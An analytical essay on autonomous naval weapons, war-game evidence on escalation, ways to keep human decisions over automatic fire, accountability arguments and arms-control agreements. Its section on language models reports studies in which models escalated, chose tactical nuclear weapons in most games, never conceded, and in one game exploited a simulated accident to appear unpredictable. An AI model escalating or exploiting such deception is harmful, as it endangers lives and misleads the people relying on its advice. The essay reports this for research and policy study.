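3. On its AI's instructions, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in the move, and the blockade failed.
4. China turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
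5. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.
6. Japan and the United States sank a Chinese submarine with a crew aboard. These were the first deaths.
7. China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, which suffered damage and casualties despite their defences and withdrew. China declared victory.

The American side said that it would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

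The automatic defences in the second move provoked nobody, which fits the argument that weapons that can only stop an incoming attack need not alarm a rival. But nobody attacked those ships during the exercise, so the game did not test what happens when an automatic defence fires by mistake.

The escalation had other causes. The Americans could not tell what a one-ship blockade was meant to achieve, and the Chinese side may have thought it safe to attack uncrewed vessels and aircraft. After two such attacks, Japan and the United States decided to tolerate no more and sank the submarine. The side that had mostly kept people in charge of its decisions therefore took the first lethal step.

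RAND concluded that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, which was close to how Japan and the United States operated in the game. It judged escalation most likely when machines make the decisions and people are exposed to attack, which was close to how China operated. The disadvantage of the American and Japanese approach was that it left China to choose when to escalate.

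A single game is weak evidence for that conclusion. The two sides differed in their aims as well as in who made decisions and how many people they put at risk. China began the game trying to impose its will, and might have escalated just as far with human admirals and an uncrewed submarine.

RAND also reported that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. This is hard to match to the moves above, none of which clearly resulted from a machine firing before anyone could stop it. RAND's observation that players changed the autonomy settings of their weapons to signal resolve is more solid, because it describes what players did. A captain who did this in a real crisis would switch on automatic fire to show an enemy resolve, even if a person had plenty of time to decide.

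*Algorithmic Stability* describes a more controlled set of crisis games that CSIS, a Washington research organisation, ran in 2023. CSIS randomly varied how much AI a rival great power had. This had no observable effect on the players' strategies, which continued to combine diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools. The result is some evidence that a rival's AI is not alarming in itself. However, a country's general level of AI is much broader than whether its ships fire automatically, so players might still react to ships that do.

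### Losing a drone and losing a crew

The evidence that uncrewed forces can calm a crisis comes from a better-designed study. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams and gave every team the same crisis, in which the fictional country of Katunia shoots down an American reconnaissance aircraft in a US ally's airspace. Each team acted as a military planning staff and had 30 minutes to recommend a response. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, and three that it was a crewed MC-12 whose four crew members had died.

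All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, and two would also have sent troops into Katunia to recover the bodies. "The gloves are off," said a colonel on one of the three teams. None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a strike. "We are not going to war over a Predator," said an officer on one of them.

After the loss, the drone teams worried that doing nothing would invite attacks on crewed aircraft, and they proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and shows of force.

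Lin-Greenberg did not calculate statistics from the seven teams, but the split is unlikely to be luck. If three of the teams would have recommended a strike whichever aircraft they lost, random assignment had a 1 in 35 chance of giving the crewed aircraft to exactly those three, because there are 35 ways to choose three teams from seven. The result may still not generalize, because all seven teams faced the same scenario and all the players had American military backgrounds.

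A survey of 158 US military officers supported the result. They read a similar story and chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot was rescued. The officers were therefore reacting to more than deaths, and seemed to treat an attack on an aircraft with someone inside as a different kind of act.

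These experiments tested the effect of removing the crew, but not of removing the human decision to fire. The Predator was unarmed and had a remote pilot, and no weapon in the scenario fired by itself. The teams also responded to a script instead of a live opponent, so the experiments could not show what Katunia would have done next.

Milder responses to the loss of a drone do not necessarily mean fewer conflicts, because losses may become more frequent. In a separate war game, Lin-Greenberg found that players may be readier to shoot down a rival's aircraft if it is a drone. Suppose, hypothetically, that a country loses two crewed aircraft a year and retaliates with a strike after 40 per cent of losses, an average of 0.8 strikes a year. If it switches to drones, loses ten a year and retaliates after 10 per cent of losses, the average rises to one strike a year.

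### The strike that Trump called off in June 2019

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a Navy surveillance drone worth about $130 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, which the United States denied. President Trump told reporters that day that nobody had been in the drone and that a crew would have made "a big, big difference".

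Trump approved a strike anyway. The next day he wrote on Twitter that US forces had been ready to hit three Iranian sites when he asked how many people would die, and a general told him 150. He said he stopped the attack ten minutes before it was due because killing that many people was not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone. Lin-Greenberg notes that the United States responded with a cyberattack instead. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) likewise argues that the loss did not start a wider war because the aircraft was a drone.

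A pre-set strike would have gone ahead, as it would have over Cuba in 1962. A programmer could have added a limit on expected deaths, but someone would have had to decide in advance how many Iranians it was acceptable to kill over a drone.

The case is less simple as an argument for human control, because the same person ordered the strike and cancelled it. Having time to ask another question before launch helped. The delay led to no American deaths, so the case does not count against automatic interception, where there may be no time for another question.

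Iran's decision also depended, by its own account, on whether a crew was aboard. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, said that a crewed American P-8 with about 35 people aboard had been flying near the drone, and that Iran had chosen not to shoot at it. If that is right, the crew protected the P-8, which fits RAND's suggestion that crewed forces may deter an attack better than uncrewed ones.

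It is impossible to know whether Trump would have let the June 2019 strike go ahead if the aircraft had carried a crew. His own account is the main evidence for his reasons, and he may also have had others, such as a wish to avoid a war in the Middle East. Leaders sometimes hold back even after many deaths. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft and killed 31 people. The United States sent a large force to the area, but President Nixon did not order a strike.

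Two incidents in 2015 come closer to a fair comparison because they involved the same countries. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The difference in Russia's response is consistent with Lin-Greenberg's experiments, but the jet was also the second Russian aircraft lost in two months, and Russia may have been running out of patience anyway.

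### Language models in invented crises

Some researchers have replaced the human players with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Discover Magazine's *AI Wargames More Likely to End in Nuclear Attack* describes an early example by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, published in 2024. They tested GPT-4, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Llama 2. In each run, copies of one model controlled eight fictional countries for 14 turns. All five models escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. No people played the same game, so the experiment could not show whether officials would have done better.

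*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how 214 national security experts and two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, handled the same fictional US–China crisis. In the scenario, set in 2026, an American carrier group with AI-enabled weapons faces Chinese maritime militia vessels. The models' choices overlapped a good deal with the experts' but were more aggressive in some respects.

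The models' aggressiveness and the number of actions they selected also depended on whether the researchers had them write out a discussion among the players first or state the team's actions directly. The written discussions contained little real exchange, and describing the players' backgrounds and preferences did not change the results as it should have. A government that used such a model as an adviser might therefore get a more warlike recommendation just because someone worded the request differently.

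Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models in a harder test. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an action, and then privately chose its actual action, which could differ from the announced one. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games.

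| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | Once, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | Twice, both through simulated accidents |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. When one side took a nuclear step, whether an alert or something more serious, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

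GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. The deadline limited the number of turns, not the time the model had to decide, so these games did not test whether quick decisions are worse than slow ones. GPT-5.2 had a reason to gamble because a losing position became final at the deadline. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which could account for part of the change.

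The simulated accidents are closer to the subject of automatic weapons. In 86 per cent of the games, the program at least once replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one and told only the side responsible. The opponent could not distinguish the accident from a deliberate attack. The side responsible did not always try to correct this impression, and sometimes used it to its advantage. After one accident, GPT-5.2 wrote that its rival might now believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably, and treated this as an opportunity. In another game, GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign that it called "controlled", and an accident turned the campaign into all-out war.

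No people played Payne's game, so it does not show that officials would have used fewer nuclear weapons than the models did. Every game ended with a winner, which may have encouraged the models to treat the crisis as a contest. Payne says nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and presents the games mainly as a way to study how the models reason.

Nuclear use was rare in Rivera's simulations and nearly universal in Payne's, which used newer models. The difference may come at least partly from the scenarios, because Payne's were nuclear crises from the start and offered many nuclear options. Finding out whether newer models are more dangerous would require running old and new ones through the same game. Payne does see some continuity with an earlier tournament of simple cooperation games, in which an older Gemini model was also ruthless and OpenAI's models were also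 restrained.

The companies have since replaced all three models Payne tested. Payne has released the code, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the tournament with the newer models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests frontier models on a broader range of scenarios, including arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, but it does not replicate Payne's games.

These results matter for an AI that advises leaders on retaliation or makes that decision for them. They apply only indirectly to a ship's automatic defences, for instance if such an adviser recommended that a fleet switch its weapons to automatic fire. A fire-control system follows fixed rules. Those rules don't account for reputation or a rival's intentions, and the system doesn't become more aggressive when a question is reworded.

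### Where the studies agree, and how to settle the rest

The studies agree most about misread signals. The Americans in RAND's game could not interpret a blockade designed by software. In Payne's games, Claude took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weak resolve shortly before GPT-5.2 threatened strategic nuclear strikes and won. Burgess Laird, who contributed to the RAND report, also warned in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that if one side slows its attacks to leave room for talks, weapons programmed to exploit every opening might respond by attacking harder.

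Existing rules for avoiding incidents at sea do little about this problem. Some require precautions such as a constant lookout, which an uncrewed vessel cannot post, and others cover only crewed ships and aircraft. In a tabletop exercise on uncrewed vessels and aircraft, reported by Breaking Defense, experts favoured safety protocols for the United States even if China refused to adopt them.

The evidence on speed is weaker than its prominence in the debate suggests. Laird shares Horowitz's concerns about first strikes and loss of control, and RAND reported that speed led to inadvertent escalation in its game. But none of these studies varied how long players had to decide in the same crisis, so none measured how much difference speed makes.

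The results on uncrewed forces seem to conflict. Lin-Greenberg's teams showed restraint after losing a drone, whereas in RAND's game a series of attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft led to the sinking of a crewed submarine. The most likely explanation is that Lin-Greenberg measured the response to a single loss, while RAND's players went through several. Lin-Greenberg had written that repeated attacks on drones might provoke a stronger response. MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes a later book by Lin-Greenberg, which says that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". These intermediate steps give leaders more chances to stop, but also make the next escalation look minor.

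An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by having two live teams play several rounds after one side destroys the other's ship. The organisers would vary three things at random: whether the ship had a crew, whether an officer or an automatic rule fired the weapon, and whether the team that lost the ship had two minutes or two hours to respond.

| If escalation depends mainly on | The games should show |
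|---|---|
| Danger to a crew | Milder responses to the loss of an empty ship, whoever or whatever fired |
| Doubt about what a machine's action means | Different responses to a person's shot and an automatic one, even when the loss is the same |
| Lack of time | Harsher responses from teams with two minutes, whatever they lost |
| Accumulated losses | Restraint in early rounds that disappears in later ones |

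If a weapon fires automatically, players might forgive the machine's error more easily than an officer's decision to fire, or they might suspect that the other side was using the machine as an excuse.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose 30 per cent of teams retaliate with a strike under one condition and 50 per cent under the other. With the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent risk of a false positive and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference), the number of games needed under each condition is about:

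n ≈ 7.84 × [0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5] / (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 90

The same 180 games could test all three factors, because each condition would apply in half of them. With two teams of four per game, the experiment would need 1,440 players, about 50 times as many as Lin-Greenberg recruited. Testing whether the factors reinforce one another would take even more. In *Game of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) wrote that an ideal experiment would include hundreds of games, but that even simple ones are difficult to organise.

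Surveys of officers could test how the presence of a crew and an automatic shot affect escalation much more cheaply than war games, though a questionnaire cannot easily reproduce several rounds against an opponent. Language models could play thousands of complete games, but an article in War on the Rocks argues that researchers need to calibrate AI players before relying on them. The comparison by Lamparth and colleagues supports this. The models often chose as the experts did, but a change in the instructions alone made them more aggressive.

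## Ways to keep a human decision, and the case for and against each

Suppose a destroyer is sailing through a strait when four subsonic missiles come over the horizon, 27.6 kilometres away. On the round figures used earlier for a warship's defences, the crew has 63 seconds to identify them, decide and launch. An unidentified aircraft 40 kilometres away will be overhead in 160 seconds. The missiles seem to have come from a headland in a country that has no quarrel with the ship's government, although an armed group operates there. The ship's own radar has tracked only the last 28 kilometres of their flight, and such missiles could have turned before that.

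The crew could shoot at the missiles, the aircraft or the headland. Five arrangements would each give people a different part in those decisions:

| Arrangement | What the person knows | What the person can stop | How it fails | Targets it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every shot | What the screen shows about this track | Any shot, by doing nothing | Too many tracks, or approval without checking | Aircraft, crewed ships, sites on land, slow drones |
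| Veto within a fixed window | The same, with less time to check it | Any shot, by acting in time | The person is late, distracted or too trusting | Missiles that leave some time to spare |
| Limits on target type, area and duration | What the area was like when the captain set the limits | Whole categories of shot, in advance | The situation changes | Missiles, torpedoes, submarines in closed waters |
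| Automatic interception, with counterattack reserved to people | Little about each missile, more about its launcher | Any shot at an aircraft, ship or coast | Software takes an aircraft for a missile | Incoming weapons |
| Forced pause after the first exchange | What the exchange destroyed, and how the other government explains it | Further attacks | The enemy uses the pause to prepare | Bases and other targets that will still be there later |

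### Approval, veto and what happens when nobody acts

An officer who must approve every shot would probably approve the four interceptions together. The aircraft and the headland are safe for the moment, because the ship does not fire until someone approves it.

A person cannot approve each strike when many weapons are released at once. Work gives the example of an American dispenser that releases 40 small guided weapons over a group of vehicles, seconds before the weapons strike. Approving each strike would take 40 operators, so in practice a person can only approve the attack on the whole group before the release.

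A veto works only if the officer has time to check the planned shot and the ship still has time to defend itself. Suppose the combat system announces each planned shot and then waits 20 seconds. If forming a track takes five seconds, the interceptors launch 25 seconds after the missiles appear. That leaves time for a second attempt against slower missiles, but against missiles at Mach 2.5 the interceptors must launch within 21 seconds, so they would be too late to save the ship. The designers would have to shorten the wait for faster missiles, until the officer had no time to check anything.

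Approval and veto have different results only when nobody acts. Let p be the chance that a track is hostile, M the number of people who die if the ship ignores a hostile one, and E the number who die if it shoots at a harmless one. Firing by default then costs fewer lives on average when:

p > E / (E + M)

Suppose every ignored attacker would kill 37 people, as the attack on USS Stark did. If the harmless object would be a friendly jet with a crew of two, firing by default is better whenever the chance of a hostile track is above 5 per cent. If it would be an airliner with 290 people aboard, the chance has to be above 89 per cent. This crude calculation leaves out the risk of starting a war, but it suggests that a ship shouldn't have one default for everything. If the officer does nothing, the ship should launch interceptors at the low, fast tracks but not at the aircraft. The choice of default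 matters more because supervisors tend to over-trust the machine.

### Limits that shrink the risk

A captain can avoid the 63-second problem by setting limits beforehand. A rule that allows fire only at fast objects below 30 metres that are closing on the ship covers the four missiles but excludes an aircraft at normal height, and a limit on area excludes the headland. The weakness is that the captain's decision is based only on what they knew when they set the limits.

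How much that matters depends on how widely and how long the rule applies:

expected mistaken shots = harmless objects entering the area per hour × hours active × share that meet the rule by mistake

Suppose 20 aircraft an hour cross a circle with a radius of 40 kilometres, the rule is active for 12 hours, and 1 aircraft in 10,000 meets its conditions by mistake. The chance of shooting at something harmless is then about 1 in 42. If the captain halves the radius, which roughly halves the traffic, and activates the rule for only half an hour, the chance falls to 1 in 2,000. This makes the risk 48 times smaller, even though the rule identifies aircraft no better than before.

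LOCAAS was a small flying munition that could search 62 square miles for hidden missile launchers and attack any it recognised. Its tests succeeded, but according to Work, the Pentagon's leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially over larger areas or longer searches. A data link would have let a person check the target, but it would have added cost and given an enemy something to attack.

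### Automatic interception, with people deciding the rest

The captain can also let the system fire only at missiles. In the strait, the interceptors launch in time, and the officer can spend the 160 seconds calling the aircraft, asking allies about it and checking its route.

The decision about the headland can wait longer. If the destroyer carries 48 interceptors and fires two at each missile, a salvo of four missiles uses up eight interceptors, and six salvos use up all of them. With a salvo every 20 minutes, the seventh arrives two hours after the first, and the ship then has only its gun to stop it. The crew and its government therefore have up to two hours to find out who is firing and to ask the coastal state to stop them. The ship could also leave, and at 30 knots it would be 110 kilometres away by then.

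This arrangement seems the best of the five for a crewed warship, but it depends on software that can distinguish missiles from aircraft. A rule that only people may decide to attack aircraft would not have saved the crew of the British Tornado that Patriot's computer misclassified as a missile. The criteria for automatic fire therefore have to be narrow enough that hardly any piloted aircraft could meet them.

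### Pauses modelled on trading halts

American stock exchanges stop all trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7 per cent in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. For 30 minutes after a first exchange of fire, a similar military rule might return a ship's automatic weapons to interception only. Nobody below a senior commander could end the pause early. Interception would have to continue because otherwise the attacker could fire unopposed during the pause.

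Unlike a stock exchange, a government can halt only its own side, so a pause cannot stop an enemy's planned attack. An enemy who knows how long the pause lasts can also use that time, for example to move a launcher. A truck carrying one at 60 kilometres an hour could be 30 kilometres from the headland when the pause ends.

Naval commanders have another reason to dislike pauses. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, points out that in missile warfare at sea the side that first attacks effectively is likely to win, so each side would fear letting the other shoot next. No two navies seem to have agreed on such a pause. A pause is easiest to defend before retaliation against a base, which can't move away in half an hour.

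### Who answers for a mistake

If a ship's computer shoots down an airliner by mistake, someone ought to answer for the deaths. Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible. The programmers can say that they warned of the weapon's limits, and the commander can say that nobody could have predicted what it would do. Punishing the machine would be pointless. Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon is wrong, because a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for wrongful deaths.

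Sparrow's argument depends on the weapon being unpredictable. A captain who activates a rule to fire at low, fast, inbound objects can foresee nearly everything it will hit, and can fairly take the blame for the rare exception. Destroying a missile usually kills nobody. Destroying an uncrewed satellite kills nobody directly, but if the satellite carried emergency calls or nuclear warnings, people might die in ways that the officer who set the rule could not foresee. The argument is strongest when a learning system selects a crewed ship by itself, and much weaker when an officer chose that ship.

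### Whether killing needs deliberation

Peter Asaro, an American philosopher, argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that a person has to consider whether each killing is justified, much as a court considers the case before it, and that a rule written in advance cannot do this. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, made a similar argument in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council and called on governments to suspend work on these weapons.

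A missile or an uncrewed satellite has nobody aboard whose death would need this deliberation. But the argument still applies because the system might mistake a piloted aircraft for a missile, and somebody has to consider how much of that risk to accept before switching it on.

If the argument means that someone must deliberate about every sailor on a crewed ship, it sets a standard navies have never met, since a torpedo kills the cooks along with the gunners. But an officer can consider whether a particular ship has to be sunk now, when it may be surrendering, rescuing survivors or heading home. If a machine attacked every ship of a certain class, nobody would make that judgement. In a talk summarised by CRUSER (2015), a robotics research programme at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Sparrow also listed duties towards people lost at sea among the ethical difficulties of autonomous vessels.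 An uncrewed boat that sinks a ship may have no way to pick up the survivors.

In his later article *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow accepted that the case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is stronger than critics had allowed. His remaining objection was that such targeting fails to respect the enemy's humanity. He acknowledged that the strongest version of this objection works only if the robot does the killing, and not if a person kills by means of the robot. When an Aegis captain has just switched on a narrow rule, it seems closer to the truth to say that the captain kills by means of the system.

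### Control without a finger on the button

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). It has two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The whole system, people included, responds to the moral reasons of those who use it and to the facts that matter.
- **Tracing.** The outcome leads back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may blame them for it.

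This test explains the accident record better than just asking who pressed the button. In April 2003, people ordered a Patriot battery to ready its launchers, but none of them understood that it would then fire by itself, so tracing failed. On USS Gettysburg, the captain made the decision and can answer for it, but tracking failed because neither the crew nor the equipment responded to the fact that the jets were friendly.

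A narrow rule for firing at missiles, set by a captain who knows its faults, could meet both conditions without anyone approving the shot. A rule for protecting a satellite probably could not, because the distance and speed of an approaching spacecraft do not reveal why it is approaching. Against a crewed ship, the system would have to respond to surrender or distress, which radar cannot detect. The theory's weakness is that both conditions come in degrees, and it does not specify how much control is enough.

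### The case for deciding in advance

Armed forces already make many of these judgements before anybody fires. Air defence crews work under one of three weapons-control orders, as Will Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative American think tank, describes in a 2026 column for Blaze Media:

| Order | What the crew may shoot at | In the strait |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Only what threatens them, or what a commander orders | The missiles |
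| Weapons tight | Only targets positively identified as hostile | The missiles, and the aircraft if somebody identifies it as hostile |
| Weapons free | Anything not positively identified as friendly | The missiles and the aircraft |

Thibeau argues that a commander exercises judgement by choosing the order, not by approving each shot, and that the same should hold for machines. The public already trusts commanders to do this with human crews. Someone can also answer for each order, which is a direct reply to Sparrow. Golden Dome's planned automation setting rests on a similar idea.

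This is a serious argument, but it leaves out that a crew under "weapons free" may still hold fire, as Gettysburg's crew did with the third jet. A machine shoots at whatever the order allows, so an order that is tolerable for people may be too loose for a machine. Thibeau would allow the loosest orders only where it is easy to tell targets from bystanders. He suggests the Taiwan Strait in a declared conflict, with little civilian traffic. But civilian ships may not stay away, since tankers kept sailing through Hormuz during a war in 2026.

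Crews can also die if their ship's defences respond too slowly. Deptula warns that most proposed restrictions are likely to put more lives at risk, and sailors died on Stark and Hanit when the ships' defences were not ready to fire. Work adds that commanders might go back to unguided weapons if a person had to be able to stop every weapon until the last moment. Half the American bombs dropped on Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet from their targets. Work thinks a person exercises enough judgement by deliberately deciding to begin a lawful attack, even if a machine completes it.

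Another argument against requiring a human decision is that the enemy may not wait for one. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recounts that Work asked while in office how the United States should respond if its rivals' machines make decisions faster, "even if they're bad". A later CNAS study, *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), predicts that both sides in a major war between the United States and China would drop any limits they had placed on their own autonomous weapons.

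All of this is convincing for the four missiles. It is much less convincing for the aircraft, because the officer has a couple of minutes to decide, and it hardly applies to the headland. Copying an enemy who decides quickly but badly is also a poor choice when the crew has time to decide well.

### What the 1972 agreement achieved

Rival navies can also make it less likely that anybody has to decide whether to open fire. In the 1960s American and Soviet ships bumped each other, and their aircraft flew mock attacks. On 25 May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after several close passes by the carrier USS Essex, killing its whole crew. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972 to help prevent such incidents.

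According to the Federation of American Scientists, the agreement required ships to keep a safe distance and banned them from simulating attacks or shining lights at the other side's bridge. Each navy had to give three to five days' notice of dangerous activities, but the agreement did not limit any weapons. Complaints went through naval attachés, and officers from both sides met every year to review them.

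Within two years of the U.S.-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year, according to figures cited by Pedrozo (2012) in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*. During the 1973 Middle East war, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident. Relations between the two governments were already improving, so the agreement can't be the only reason for these results.

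The agreement's record when relations were bad is better evidence. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Washington complained of repeated violations near the landing ship USS Harlan County. Officials considered postponing the annual meeting but went to Moscow on schedule (Winkler, 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese search for wreckage. The United States protested under the agreement and the harassment stopped, according to American officers quoted in *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016).

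The agreement did not stop deliberate provocation. Soviet warships bumped American ones in the Black Sea in 1988, and Russian jets made low passes over the destroyer USS Donald Cook in 2016. But the two navies were still meeting under it in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

### Rules for vessels with nobody aboard

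In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and struck it, and the drone was lost. Shugart writes that this behaviour would have broken the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew. The 2014 memorandum between the United States and China on encounters at sea and in the air also appears to leave out uncrewed warships. For instance, it tells commanders not to point lasers at people but does not tell them to avoid blinding a vessel's sensors.

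The 1972 agreement would be hard to program into a vessel as it stands, because it sets no distances. Moscow wanted fixed distances, but the US Navy refused and still prefers general rules of conduct, according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute. Autonomous vessels give Washington a new reason to reconsider fixed distances, because software has to be given a number, while an experienced captain knows roughly what "well clear" means.

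CNAS proposed an "autonomous incidents agreement" in 2021, and *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* (Kahn, 2023) called for one that would also set out what governments should do after an accident. The CNAS proposal includes a "shoot-second posture", in which an autonomous vessel fires only after somebody has fired at it. If every vessel worked this way, none would start a fight on purpose. A vessel that wrongly detected an attack could still start a fight by mistake, and it could kill a crew, which a vessel limited to interception is much less likely to do.

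CNAS also suggested marking vessels to show how autonomous they are. Its 2024 study gives good reason to doubt this would work, since outsiders cannot readily verify whether a vessel is operating autonomously or what its software will do under attack. They can see where it goes, how close it comes and often whether it is armed, so rules about visible behaviour are more promising than rules about software.

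Shugart expects such rules to be of limited use in a full crisis, when either side might ignore them. He told Breaking Defense, in *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, that he favours adopting them even if China refuses, because the United States would probably program its vessels to follow them anyway. Pedrozo opposed an American agreement with China modelled on the 1972 one, partly because most of the harassment came from fishing boats and civilian agencies, which a deal between navies would not cover. An agreement about autonomous vessels would have the same gap if it applied only to warships.

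Civilian rules are further along. The International Maritime Organization adopted a safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026, but it is not yet mandatory, according to *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Friedman, 2026). For orbit, an article in The Space Review describes a proposal for an "Incidents in Outer Space" agreement but expresses doubt that the idea still has merit.

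### Hotlines and time to use them

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It proved useful in 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty during the Six-Day War and President Johnson used the line to tell Soviet leaders why American carrier aircraft were flying towards the ship. An automatic system tracking those aircraft would not have had that explanation.

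China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House gave no starting date for the AI channel, and it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted.

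On 19 November the two presidents also reached an understanding about military decisions. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to Report's *Trump and Xi agree to restrict AI use in military operations* (2026). The Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) mentions only keeping AI under human control. Neither account defines a major action. The term presumably covers striking the headland but not shooting down a missile.

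Regular talks between the US and China have been less dependable than those of the Cold War. Beijing suspended the maritime safety meetings in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The latest round took place in Shanghai during the November summit, and a separate working group on crisis communication had met in Washington earlier that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Shugart thinks Chinese officials treat such channels as a reward for good behaviour, which makes the channels least reliable in a crisis.

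Even a dependable hotline could not help the destroyer's crew in the 63 seconds before they have to fire at the missiles. But it could help their government decide what to do about the headland over the next two hours, provided that no automatic system has already attacked the headland.

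## The rules on automatic fire and the talks on new ones

Shooting down a missile counts as an attack under international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), the main treaty on how armed forces may fight, defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence". The law therefore applies to a gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles as much as to a bomber.

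### What the law requires of an attacker

Armed forces must distinguish between civilians and combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarises. The Protocol turns this into four duties:

- Attack only military objectives.
- Do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
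- Do everything feasible to verify the target, and choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low.
- Cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or protected, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive.

Suppose missiles are approaching a destroyer in a busy strait, with an unidentified aircraft nearby and a tanker a few kilometres away. The missiles are plainly military objectives. Stray shells from the destroyer's gun could hit the tanker, but saving a warship and its crew is a large military advantage, so a small risk to the tanker would probably be lawful. The crew cannot lawfully attack the aircraft, however, until they have done what they feasibly can to identify it.

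At sea, these duties rest mostly on custom, the practices states follow because they regard them as law. The Protocol's detailed rules mainly protect civilians on land. For fighting between ships, it requires only "all reasonable precautions" and leaves the rest to older naval law. The United States, Iran and Türkiye are not parties to the Protocol.

Two manuals set out the naval rules, though neither binds any government. An international group of lawyers and naval officers finished the San Remo Manual in 1994. The US Naval War College led the work on the Newport Manual, published in 2023, which covers newer equipment such as uncrewed vessels. The San Remo Manual applies the four duties to anyone who plans, decides on or carries out an attack at sea, including attacks with missiles fired over the horizon.

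Naval law is in one respect easy for a machine to apply, because an enemy warship is a lawful target in wartime whatever it is doing, so software does not have to work out how people are using it. But hospital ships, liners carrying only civilians, small coastal fishing boats and warships that have surrendered are exempt from attack. A warship may signal surrender by hauling down its flag, which radar cannot detect.

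### Whether a decision made hours earlier is enough

The law does not limit how far in advance someone may decide on an attack. Air forces, for example, may choose which bridges to bomb days beforehand. A captain who approves a rule for automatic fire is among those who "plan or decide upon" the attack, in the Protocol's words, and so bears its duties even if a computer picks the moment to fire.

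The captain's information gets old. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that people who use these weapons will probably not know what the weapons will strike, or when and where. According to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ireland argued at the Geneva talks that the longer a system operates and the further it ranges, the less an operator's original assessment of the target is worth.

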